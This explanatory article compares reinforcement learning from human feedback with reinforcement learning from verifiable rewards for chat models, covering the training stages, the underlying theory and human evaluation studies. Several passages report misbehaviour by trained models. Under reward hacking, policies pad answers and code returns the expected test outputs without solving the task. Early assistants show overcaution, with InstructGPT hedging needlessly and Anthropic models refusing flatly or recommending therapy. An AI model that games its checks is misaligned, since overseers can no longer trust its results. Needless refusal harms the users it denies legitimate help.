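# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in chat models, and whether reinforcement learning without it can do the same job

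## How a chat model is trained, and what it would mean to drop human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for turning a language model into an assistant. People compare the model's responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which response a person would prefer, and further training pushes the first model toward responses that the second scores highly. Most chat models since 2022 have gone through some version of it. Since late 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) at scale. In RLVR, a program computes the reward by checking whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. This has brought large gains in mathematics and programming without anyone comparing responses, and some people now ask whether it makes human feedback unnecessary. That depends on what each stage of training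 contributes and on exactly what would be removed.

### From continuing text to answering a request

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Pretraining does not favour answering a request over any other plausible continuation, and almost anything may follow a request on a web page.

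In January 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, illustrated the problem with a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, might respond with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022) reported Leike as saying that the model was also likely to write more requests of the same form, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. Both are reasonable continuations of the prompt, which could well appear in a list of similar requests.

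The base model often contains the knowledge needed to answer a question. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, shows how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and stray facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from that model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Developers use the term "post-training" for the training that turned the first model into the second.

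Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them by the same next-token prediction as before. Later chat models adopted the recipe used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned version of GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, and trained the model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For the Moon prompt, a contractor would write a few sentences that a small child could understand, and training would make that text more probable after that request. After enough examples, the model also answers requests that nobody demonstrated.

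Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the training objective used for imitation does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. The model also learns to reproduce weak demonstrations along with good ones. And a demonstration shows one acceptable response, but not which responses to avoid.

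So developers next ask people to judge responses instead of writing them. Suppose the fine-tuned model produces two responses to the Moon prompt. One tells the child that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them home for everyone to see. The other is accurate but opens with the thrust of the rocket's first stage. A labeller reads both and picks the better one. Picking is quicker than writing, and people can do it for responses they could not have written. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by showing labellers four to nine responses at a time and asking for a ranking, which yields many pairwise comparisons at once.

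Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the model tries, far more than people could supply by hand. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a copy of the fine-tuned model, removed the final layer, which turns its internal state into predictions of the next token, and trained the copy to output a single number for a prompt and a response. Training raises the number for the response the labeller preferred and lowers it for the other. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. The scores reflect the preferences of particular people, mostly the labellers and the researchers who instructed them, and Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that they were not aiming for any broader notion of human values.

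In the reinforcement learning stage, the model being trained, called the policy, receives new prompts without demonstrations. It generates a response, the reward model scores the whole response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The InstructGPT run used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, none with a human label, so human judgement entered only through the reward model. The reward also includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the fine-tuned model it started from. Without this penalty, the policy can drift toward text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's responses and repeat the process.

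The reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want, and training raises that score whether or not the responses improve. Raising the score without doing better at what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it said that the model was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. A policy that learns this preference will add paragraphs to an explanation of the Moon landing meant for a six-year-old, making it less useful to the child.

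### A reward that a program can check

For some prompts, nobody needs to estimate a preference. Lambert gives an example in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the same textbook: "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short program extracts the answer and compares it with 77, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Such a program is called a verifier, as is a language model that marks responses right or wrong against a reference answer. In the simple case, the verifier checks only the final answer, so the policy can reach 77 by any route.

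Code works similarly. The verifier runs the model's program on inputs whose correct outputs are known, and rewards the program if it passes every test. Many different programs can pass, so a task doesn't need a single right answer as long as answers can be checked reliably. The people who coined the name RLVR first planned to use the term "ground truth" rewards, which would have fitted the prime number example better than code. Verifiers can also check parts of ordinary requests. If the user asked for three paragraphs, a program can confirm that the response has exactly three.

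In training with a verifier, the policy produces several answers to each of many questions, and the algorithm makes the correct ones more likely. This repeats on the same questions, sometimes hundreds of times. People still choose the problems and supply the reference answers or tests. A verifier can also have loopholes. For example, a program might return the expected outputs for the test cases without solving the problem. Exploiting such a loophole is reward hacking, just as padding an answer is.

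Developers usually apply RLVR after SFT and other training. Applying it directly to a base model, with no demonstrations or preference data, is called pure RL. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way.

When a user asks for a kind letter to a grieving friend, a program can count the words, confirm that the friend's name appears and look for spelling mistakes, but a letter could pass all these checks and still be cold, or presumptuous about the dead. There is no reference letter to compare it with, because good letters might have hardly a sentence in common, and a line that comforts one reader may hurt another. To judge whether the letter is kind, a person has to read it or a model has to predict what a reader would think. Similarly, a verifier could catch a wrong date in an answer to the Moon prompt, but it can't test whether a six-year-old would follow the explanation.

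Many of the requests people make are open-ended, meaning they have no single correct answer. When Ouyang and colleagues' labellers sorted the prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's early instruction-following models, they put about 57% under open-ended generation or brainstorming and roughly 18% under classification or question answering. Typical examples were requests for ideas to regain enthusiasm for one's career and for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. OpenAI explained in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that it used human preferences because the problems were complex and subjective, and simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported one of the best-known successes of verifiable rewards, but they still named writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build.

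RLHF does not directly check whether a response is correct. In its ChatGPT announcement, OpenAI attributed some of the model's confident errors to reinforcement learning having "currently no source of truth". A labeller who cannot check a claim may prefer the response that sounds better, and the reward model will learn the same preference. When a task has a checkable answer, a verifier can test the response against it.

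### How the two methods arose

Preference learning of this kind came to language models from games and robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of one- or two-second clips of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and say which clip was better. They then fitted a reward function to these choices and used it to train the program. They wanted to teach goals that people can recognise but can't demonstrate or write as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Because the learned reward scored most of the behaviour, people had to judge less than 1% of it, but they had to keep supplying comparisons during training to prevent the program from exploiting flaws in the reward. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts, a task for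 which the standard automatic score matched human judgement poorly. InstructGPT extended it in January 2022 to whatever customers asked for, and labellers clearly preferred the result to GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used essentially the same method but added conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's part and the assistant's.

Rewarding a program for correct results is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and researchers had tried it on language models at smaller scale before 2024. In September of that year, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name RLVR that November, in an open training recipe with verifiable rewards as its last stage. DeepSeek-R1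 came out in January 2025, and the other major developers released their own reasoning models. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) lists RLHF as the focus of development in 2022 and RLVR as the focus in 2025. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called RLVR "the de facto new major stage to add to this mix" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was describing an addition to the existing stages, although he also thought that RLVR had taken up computing power that developers had originally intended for pretraining. Lambert likewise notes that reasoning models still go through a large amount of RLHF.

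### Three proposals under one name

"Replacing RLHF" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The most radical proposal, pure RL, is to drop all human demonstrations and preferences after pretraining and train the base model only on problems with a verifier. People still select the problems and decide what counts as a correct answer. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek argued for this approach in reasoning, where they held that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power matter more than large-scale human annotation. Judging the proposal requires testing a model trained this way on writing letters and giving advice as well as on mathematics. DeepSeek itself went on to add demonstrations and preference-based rewards when it trained DeepSeek-R1, the model it meant for general use.

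A narrower proposal would drop only the reward model. In the last stage of the Tülu 3 recipe, a verifier replaces the reward model for mathematics and for instructions that a program can check. The model has already been through SFT and a round of preference training by then, so this stage starts with much of what those stages taught. Training can also use preferences without a reward model. The preference stage in Tülu 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate model to score them. Testing this proposal requires experiments that swap one reward for the other and keep the rest of the training fixed, because a comparison of two finished products would mix the effect of the reward with the effects of their other differences.

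Finally, a developer can keep a learned reward model and stop paying people for new labels. The usual substitute is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons. DeepSeek-R1's reward model for helpfulness was trained this way. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model from the same company, judged each pair of responses four times, with the order assigned at random because a judge may favour whichever comes first. Guo and colleagues averaged the four verdicts, discarded pairs with too small a difference, and kept the preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. This left 66,000 pairs. The reward was still meant to represent human preference, and DeepSeek-V3 had been through SFT and reinforcement learning of its own, so human judgement may well have influenced the new reward model indirectly. Whether this works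 depends mostly on how closely the judging model agrees with people, and on whether that agreement holds once a policy is being trained against its verdicts.

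## Theory: what a preference reward and a checkable reward can each teach

Each of a policy's responses gets a number as its reward, whether that number comes from people's choices or from a program. The training objective turns these numbers into probabilities for the responses by a fixed rule, and part of what each kind of reward can teach follows from that rule alone.

### From comparisons to scores

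Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that every response to a prompt has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the two responses have equal scores, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance that the labeller prefers A is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%. The formula allows for labellers disagreeing with each other, or for one labeller choosing differently on another day.

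To train the reward model, developers start from the choices and look for scores that would make them likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual loss for one comparison:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, and rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Over many comparisons of the same two responses, the average loss is lowest when the gap between their scores reproduces how often people chose each one. If 73 labellers in 100 chose A, that gap is about 1 point in A's favour.

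Because only score differences matter, the scores can rank one letter to a grieving friend above another but set no threshold for a good one. The lack of a threshold doesn't affect the training that follows, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues proved.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y, and ref(y) for the same probability under the reference model. In RLHF the reference is usually the model after SFT. In pure RL it is the base model. Training tries to maximise

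J(π) = expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

where KL(π ‖ ref) is the sum over all responses of π(y) × log(π(y) / ref(y)), and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. The same objective serves for a learned reward and for a verifier.

Its optimum has an exact form, which takes only a few steps to derive. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit under one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / ref(y))]

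Now define a new distribution. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

opt(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this distribution:

r(y) = β log(opt(y) / ref(y)) + β log Z

Put that into the sum, and the reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ opt)

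Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is opt.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is thus a way of copying a target distribution, and the reward shapes that target only by reweighting responses the reference model could already give. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two responses under the target, which removes Z:

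opt(A) / opt(B) = ref(A) / ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

A verifier gives every correct response a reward of 1. The exponential is therefore exactly 1 for any two correct responses, and the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model, which in pure RL is the base model. Changing the penalty strength β doesn't affect these odds.

### A worked example

Suppose 10% of a reference model's responses to a question are clear and correct, 20% are garbled but correct, and 70% are wrong. Let β be 0.5. These numbers and the rewards in the table are illustrative.

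| Reward for clear, garbled and wrong | Clear and correct | Garbled and correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Verifier: 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Preference reward: 1, 0.3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Sum of the two: 2, 1.3, 0 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The verifier's reward multiplies the probability of both kinds of correct response by exp(2), or about 7.4, before the division by Z. Accuracy rises from 30% to 76%, but garbled correct answers remain twice as common as clear ones. Garbled text now appears in half of all responses, up from a fifth.

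With the preference reward, clear answers become twice as common as garbled ones. But it leaves more wrong answers than the verifier does, because it scores a garbled correct answer only slightly above a wrong one. Adding the two rewards together keeps that ratio of clear to garbled answers and reduces wrong answers to 8%. Part of this reduction happens because the total reward is larger while the penalty is unchanged. Doubling the verifier's reward instead would reduce wrong answers further, to 4%, but 64% of answers would be garbled and only 32% clear.

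The example generously assumes that labellers can recognise a wrong answer. Suppose instead that the wrong answer is fluent, and they like it as much as the clear, correct one. The preference rewards for the clear, garbled and wrong answers become 1, 0.3 and 1, and training on them raises the share of wrong answers from 70% to 82%. Adding the verifier, which supplies the information the labellers lacked, changes the rewards to 2, 1.3 and 1. These are the table's original preference rewards with 1 added to each, so they produce the same policy: 41% clear, 20% garbled and 39% wrong.

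A fairly weak preference is enough to change a style. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate the reward gap that makes two responses equally likely at the optimum. In the example it is 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35, which under Bradley–Terry corresponds to 59% of labellers preferring the clear answer. But a learned reward can easily be wrong by 0.1, and when β is very small, a gap of that size has a huge effect. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, it makes one response more than 10^43 times as likely as another that had the same probability under the reference model.

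A verifier can't change the odds between two responses it scores the same, but it can still shift style if style is correlated with correctness. Suppose a base model writes clearly 30% of the time, and its answers are right 50% of the time when the writing is clear but only 20% of the time when it is garbled. If training removed every wrong answer and left the other odds alone, 52% of the remaining answers would be clear, entirely because clear answers are more often correct. If garbled working were more often correct, the same training would make the model less readable. For a letter or a piece of advice, there may be no correct answer for style to correlate with.

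### When nothing fixes the choice among correct answers

Some developers drop the KL penalty when they train on verifiable rewards, arguing that it holds back long chains of reasoning. The objective is then accuracy alone. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many policies then achieve the maximum accuracy. In the worked example, always giving the garbled answer would score as well as always giving the clear one. Style can drift in any direction that doesn't reduce accuracy, and a reward for correctness doesn't penalize habits such as the language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning.

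The training algorithm then decides which correct answers survive. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024 and used for DeepSeek-R1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response receives an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

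With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The two correct responses get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones −1, so the update makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The objective stops increasing once a response's probability has moved outside a set band around its old value, which keeps each update small. If all four responses fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A reward model could still rank four correct answers by clarity, so it can keep improving a policy on questions where every response already passes the verifier.

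Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, compares a response's reward with the prediction of a separate value model instead of a group average. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that this requires a fourth large model in addition to the policy, the reference model and the reward model. DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and needs no new responses. It uses the rearranged equation above to write each reward in the Bradley–Terry loss as β log(π(y) / ref(y)), because β log Z cancels between two responses to the same prompt.

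In GRPO with a verifier, all correct responses in a group get the same advantage. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows how this can reinforce chance differences between correct approaches. A correct approach that the policy already favours appears more often in the sampled group, so it gets more of the upward updates and becomes even more likely. With groups of eight, an approach that the policy takes 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of groups, and it tends to lose probability in the rest. In the paper's small simulation, with three correct outputs and no KL penalty, the output that happened to lead in the early samples took over even when all three started out equally likely.

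The proposed remedy is a penalty that pushes the policy toward using all correct solutions equally. This helps if the aim is variety. In the worked example, it would make clear and garbled answers equally common, an improvement on two to one, but it would not favor the clear answer.

In principle, a small KL penalty solves the problem without any such addition. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and the relative proportions of its correct answers unchanged. Real networks can't represent that target exactly, and the policy they learn instead may look quite different. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that has three correct outputs and two wrong ones. One policy is 93% accurate and nearly preserves the base model's mix of correct outputs. Another is 98% accurate but gives a single output 88% of the time. Once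 β is small enough, the less varied policy scores higher on the objective, because the five-point gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts but doesn't eliminate.

Raising β can also hurt performance, and how much depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared KL penalties with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training, using a model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task set, the strongest penalty preserved far more variety than rehearsal did and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, the same penalty cut the share of problems solved within eight attempts to 21%, compared with 82% for rehearsal.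 In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), the usual form of the penalty also did not prevent a loss of coverage over repeated attempts.

### How far a reward can take a model beyond its base

The formula for the optimum assumes unlimited training. If the base model gives a good response once in a billion attempts, the optimal policy may still favour that response, but training can't reinforce it until the model produces it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study how many reward evaluations training needs to reach the optimum.

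They answer with a theorem about a simplified language model. A response has N tokens, each chosen from k possibilities. Training adjusts only the final linear layer, and its input features stay fixed. Every prompt has exactly one correct response. Some setting of the layer scores each correct next token at least γ higher than every other token when the preceding tokens are correct. The outcome reward is 1 if the entire response is correct and 0 otherwise.

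On prompts where the base model already produces the correct response with probability α, a version of policy gradient (the family of algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO) can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. A base model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is therefore a workable starting point.

The barrier appears when training has to reduce the error over all prompts, including the hardest. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure the base model's readiness by its "likelihood quantile", which at the 5% level is the probability of a correct response on a prompt at the edge of the hardest 5%. If that probability is no better than blind guessing, the number of queries needed to get the average error below 5% can grow like k^N, where N is the number of tokens in the response and k is the number of options for each token.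 For 20 tokens with ten options each, k^N is 10^20. They also prove a matching lower bound, so any learning method that sees only outcome rewards needs about this many queries in some cases. More pretraining helps, but a base model trained on enough labelled examples to avoid the barrier would already be close to the target error before reinforcement learning began.

If a reward checks the response after every token, the policy can find each correct token before moving to the next. The worst-case number of tries then grows with N × k, which is 200 in the same example. In a simulation with 32 clusters of prompts, the base model's probability of giving the correct response was below one in a trillion for four clusters. Outcome rewards left that probability at essentially zero, while step-by-step rewards raised its average across the four.

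Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also looked for the pattern in a real model. For each of 500 mathematics problems, they sampled 64 answers from Qwen3-8B-Base and 64 from its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B. The post-trained model did better over most of the difficulty range, but both had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest problems. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because 64 attempts can't distinguish a very low success rate from zero, and comparing two released models doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards.

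The barrier's importance for chat models depends mainly on the assumption that only one response is correct. When a verifier checks only the final answer, a real policy can earn its first reward in many ways, and open-ended tasks allow even more. Real training also changes the features that the theorem holds fixed. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that sharp accounts of how reinforcement learning algorithms perform exist only in "relatively basic settings". The theorem is stronger evidence that outcome-based training depends on its starting point than for any particular limit on what such training can achieve.

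Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's bound doesn't favour preference rewards over verifiers either, because a reward model in RLHF normally scores the whole response, and the bound applies to queries of a learned reward model as well as a true one. A graded score might help by giving partial credit to a response that is nearly right, but their analysis covers only rewards that mark a response right or wrong. Among human contributions, it most clearly favours demonstrations, which supply every correct token directly. In their model, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy hardly grows with the length of the response. How often the base model already answers like a useful assistant is therefore important for pure RL.

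### What noisy comparisons can and cannot settle

A preference reward is weak in a different way, because someone has to estimate it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as the statistical problem of recovering a hidden quantity from noisy choices by people who differ from one another.

Carelessness is the simpler difference to model. Researchers can give each labeller a reliability c and multiply the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by c. For a gap of 1, a labeller with c = 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with c = 0.5 only 62%. If developers pool the labels and ignore c, careless choices look like weak preferences. One number per person may be too crude, since someone can judge recipes reliably but legal advice poorly.

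Real disagreement is harder to handle. Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer a short letter of condolence and 40% firmly prefer a long one. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the short letter a lead of about 0.41, the same lead it would give if everyone mildly preferred the short one. If the reference model finds both letters equally likely, the optimum produces the short one 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. At the lower value, the 40% who prefer a long letter almost never get one. Collecting more labels would measure the 60% more precisely without changing this result. Liu and colleagues argue that developers must first decide whether they are estimating an average preference, a particular group's or an individual's. Some datasets make that choice possible. PRISM, for example, records which of its 1,500 participants in 75 countries gave each judgement.

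When labels are expensive, the choice of comparisons matters too. Under Bradley–Terry, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the labeller picks a given response. Other things being equal, a pair that splits labellers evenly provides about five times as much information as one on which 95% agree. But developers still need some easy pairs, because the reward model also has to score responses that labellers would reject at once.

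Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as optimisation under a misspecified model. The policy maximises the estimated reward, and the highest-scoring responses include many that the reward model overrates. A small average error on the original comparisons is weak evidence that the model scores those responses accurately. To supplement the KL penalty, developers can average several reward models or subtract a penalty where the estimate is uncertain, but both remedies work only if the models don't share the same mistake.

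A verifier avoids most of this estimation, and Liu and colleagues attribute the statistical difficulty of learning from one to how rarely the policy succeeds. If a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 64 responses has about a 6% chance of containing a correct one. In the other 94% of groups, every reward is zero, so every GRPO advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. Easier problems, more attempts or a better starting model would help, but more careful labelling wouldn't.

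## Human evaluations of models trained with and without human feedback

Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups asked people to compare models trained on human preferences with models trained without them. The models were far weaker than current ones, and none of the studies tested RLVR. But some studies compared successive training stages of the same base model, which gives a fairly direct measure of what preferences add to pretraining and imitation.

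### Summaries of Reddit posts

For their 2020 study of summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues gathered 123,169 Reddit posts and about 65,000 human comparisons. They used the short summaries that Reddit users had added to their posts as demonstrations, and the comparisons to train the reward model. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with the Reddit users' own.

Labellers preferred summaries from a model of 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a rough measure of its size) trained with human feedback to summaries by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter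 feedback model's summaries to those by Reddit users about 65% of the time.

Labellers also scored the summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models scored highest on all four, most clearly on coverage. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for tips before his first date, a trip to the beach. The imitation model's summary mentions a date and the beach but omits that it is his first date. The feedback model's summary includes this and adds that he is nervous. Both summaries are fluent, but the feedback model's is better because it keeps what matters to the person asking.

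The imitation baseline was weak, though, because it was trained only on summaries written by Reddit users, while the feedback model was also trained on thousands of hours of work by trained labellers. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from comparing summaries and how much from better data. They also found that optimising heavily against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse, and its scores became negatively correlated with people's judgements.

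### InstructGPT and the gain over demonstrations

InstructGPT had a better baseline because its demonstrations came from hired contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors also ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs, so the total was between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Usually only one contractor judged each set of responses.

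Ouyang and colleagues reported that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3 received a carefully chosen prompt with examples. These figures combine the effects of demonstrations and preferences. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model after SFT alone separates those effects, and labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time.

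A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it. But the preference stages again had more resources than SFT. They used more labelled prompts, and the full InstructGPT run took about twelve times as much computing power as the SFT run. Both runs used far less computing power than pretraining GPT-3.

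InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarisation, where a response should use only information in the prompt, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. Demonstrations may account for much of this improvement, as with the 85% figure.

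Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. This baseline is more relevant to verifiable rewards because such collections favour tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering. The FLAN model won about 30% of comparisons against the model trained on contractors' demonstrations, and the T0 model won about 27%. This suggests that practice on easily scored tasks transfers poorly to the stories, ideas and advice that customers were requesting, though it doesn't test RLVR itself because the FLAN and T0 models learned by imitation.

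Preference training also had drawbacks. Before any correction, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, though some losses remained. The model also hedged too much. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

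### Preference training without a demonstration stage

Anthropic's assistant of April 2022 shows that preference training can work without supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started from a model trained to behave as if its prompt always contained example dialogues. Crowdworkers chatted with it, saw two responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

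Crowdworkers clearly preferred the trained models to the model they started from. They also preferred the final model's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warned that this may not carry over to real tasks. The example dialogues had already made the starting model a passable assistant, and training on comparisons then improved it.

Part of the improvement came from collecting new labels as the models improved. Over about five weeks, Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies roughly weekly and collected comparisons of the improved models' responses. To check that the gain did not come just from more data, the researchers trained two models on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only comparisons of the original model's responses and the other using an even mix of early and later ones. Crowdworkers preferred the model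 trained on the mix. The reward model needs examples from the range of quality that the policy has now reached, whether people or an AI model judge them.

The small models scored lower on benchmarks after preference training, as InstructGPT did. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved when the prompt contained no examples and scored about the same when it did. So the alignment tax is not inevitable, but preference rewards can still reduce performance on tasks where a verifier would be more accurate. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses RLHF as its first reinforcement learning stage, mainly for helpfulness and harmlessness, and uses verifiers for mathematics and competitive programming. When the developers left mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage, performance on AIME25, a competition mathematics benchmark, fell by 2%.

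Anthropic's early RLHF models also became too cautious, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they collected the data. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful response, so the comparisons gave examples of what to avoid but few of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. The models could easily learn to refuse flatly, and those refusals scored well.

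### A thousand good examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case against this effort in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 prompt-response pairs, with no preference training, to test their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format and style to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples in a consistent style should be enough.

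Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 58% against Google's Bard. LIMA matched or beat Claude, which Anthropic had trained with AI feedback, in 46% of cases and GPT-4 in 43%.

That is an impressive result for 1,000 examples, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Each opponent had its own base model and data, so GPT-4's win over LIMA and DaVinci003's loss to it may reflect differences in pretraining quality. A cleaner test would have compared LIMA with and without preference training.

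The comparison with Alpaca is more informative because Alpaca used a LLaMA model of the same size as LIMA's. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples, yet people tended to prefer LIMA. In further experiments on a smaller model, graded by ChatGPT, training on up to 16 times as many examples did not improve the results, but using more varied prompts and better example responses did. Evidently, a small set of good demonstrations can teach a model to act as an assistant better than a large set of mediocre ones.

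LIMA was weaker in long conversations because its training examples had only one turn. In 6 of 10 test conversations, it stopped following the request within three exchanges. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 example dialogues and retrained the model, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The model probably already had the ability to hold a conversation and needed only a little training to show it, since 30 dialogues seem too few to have taught that ability.

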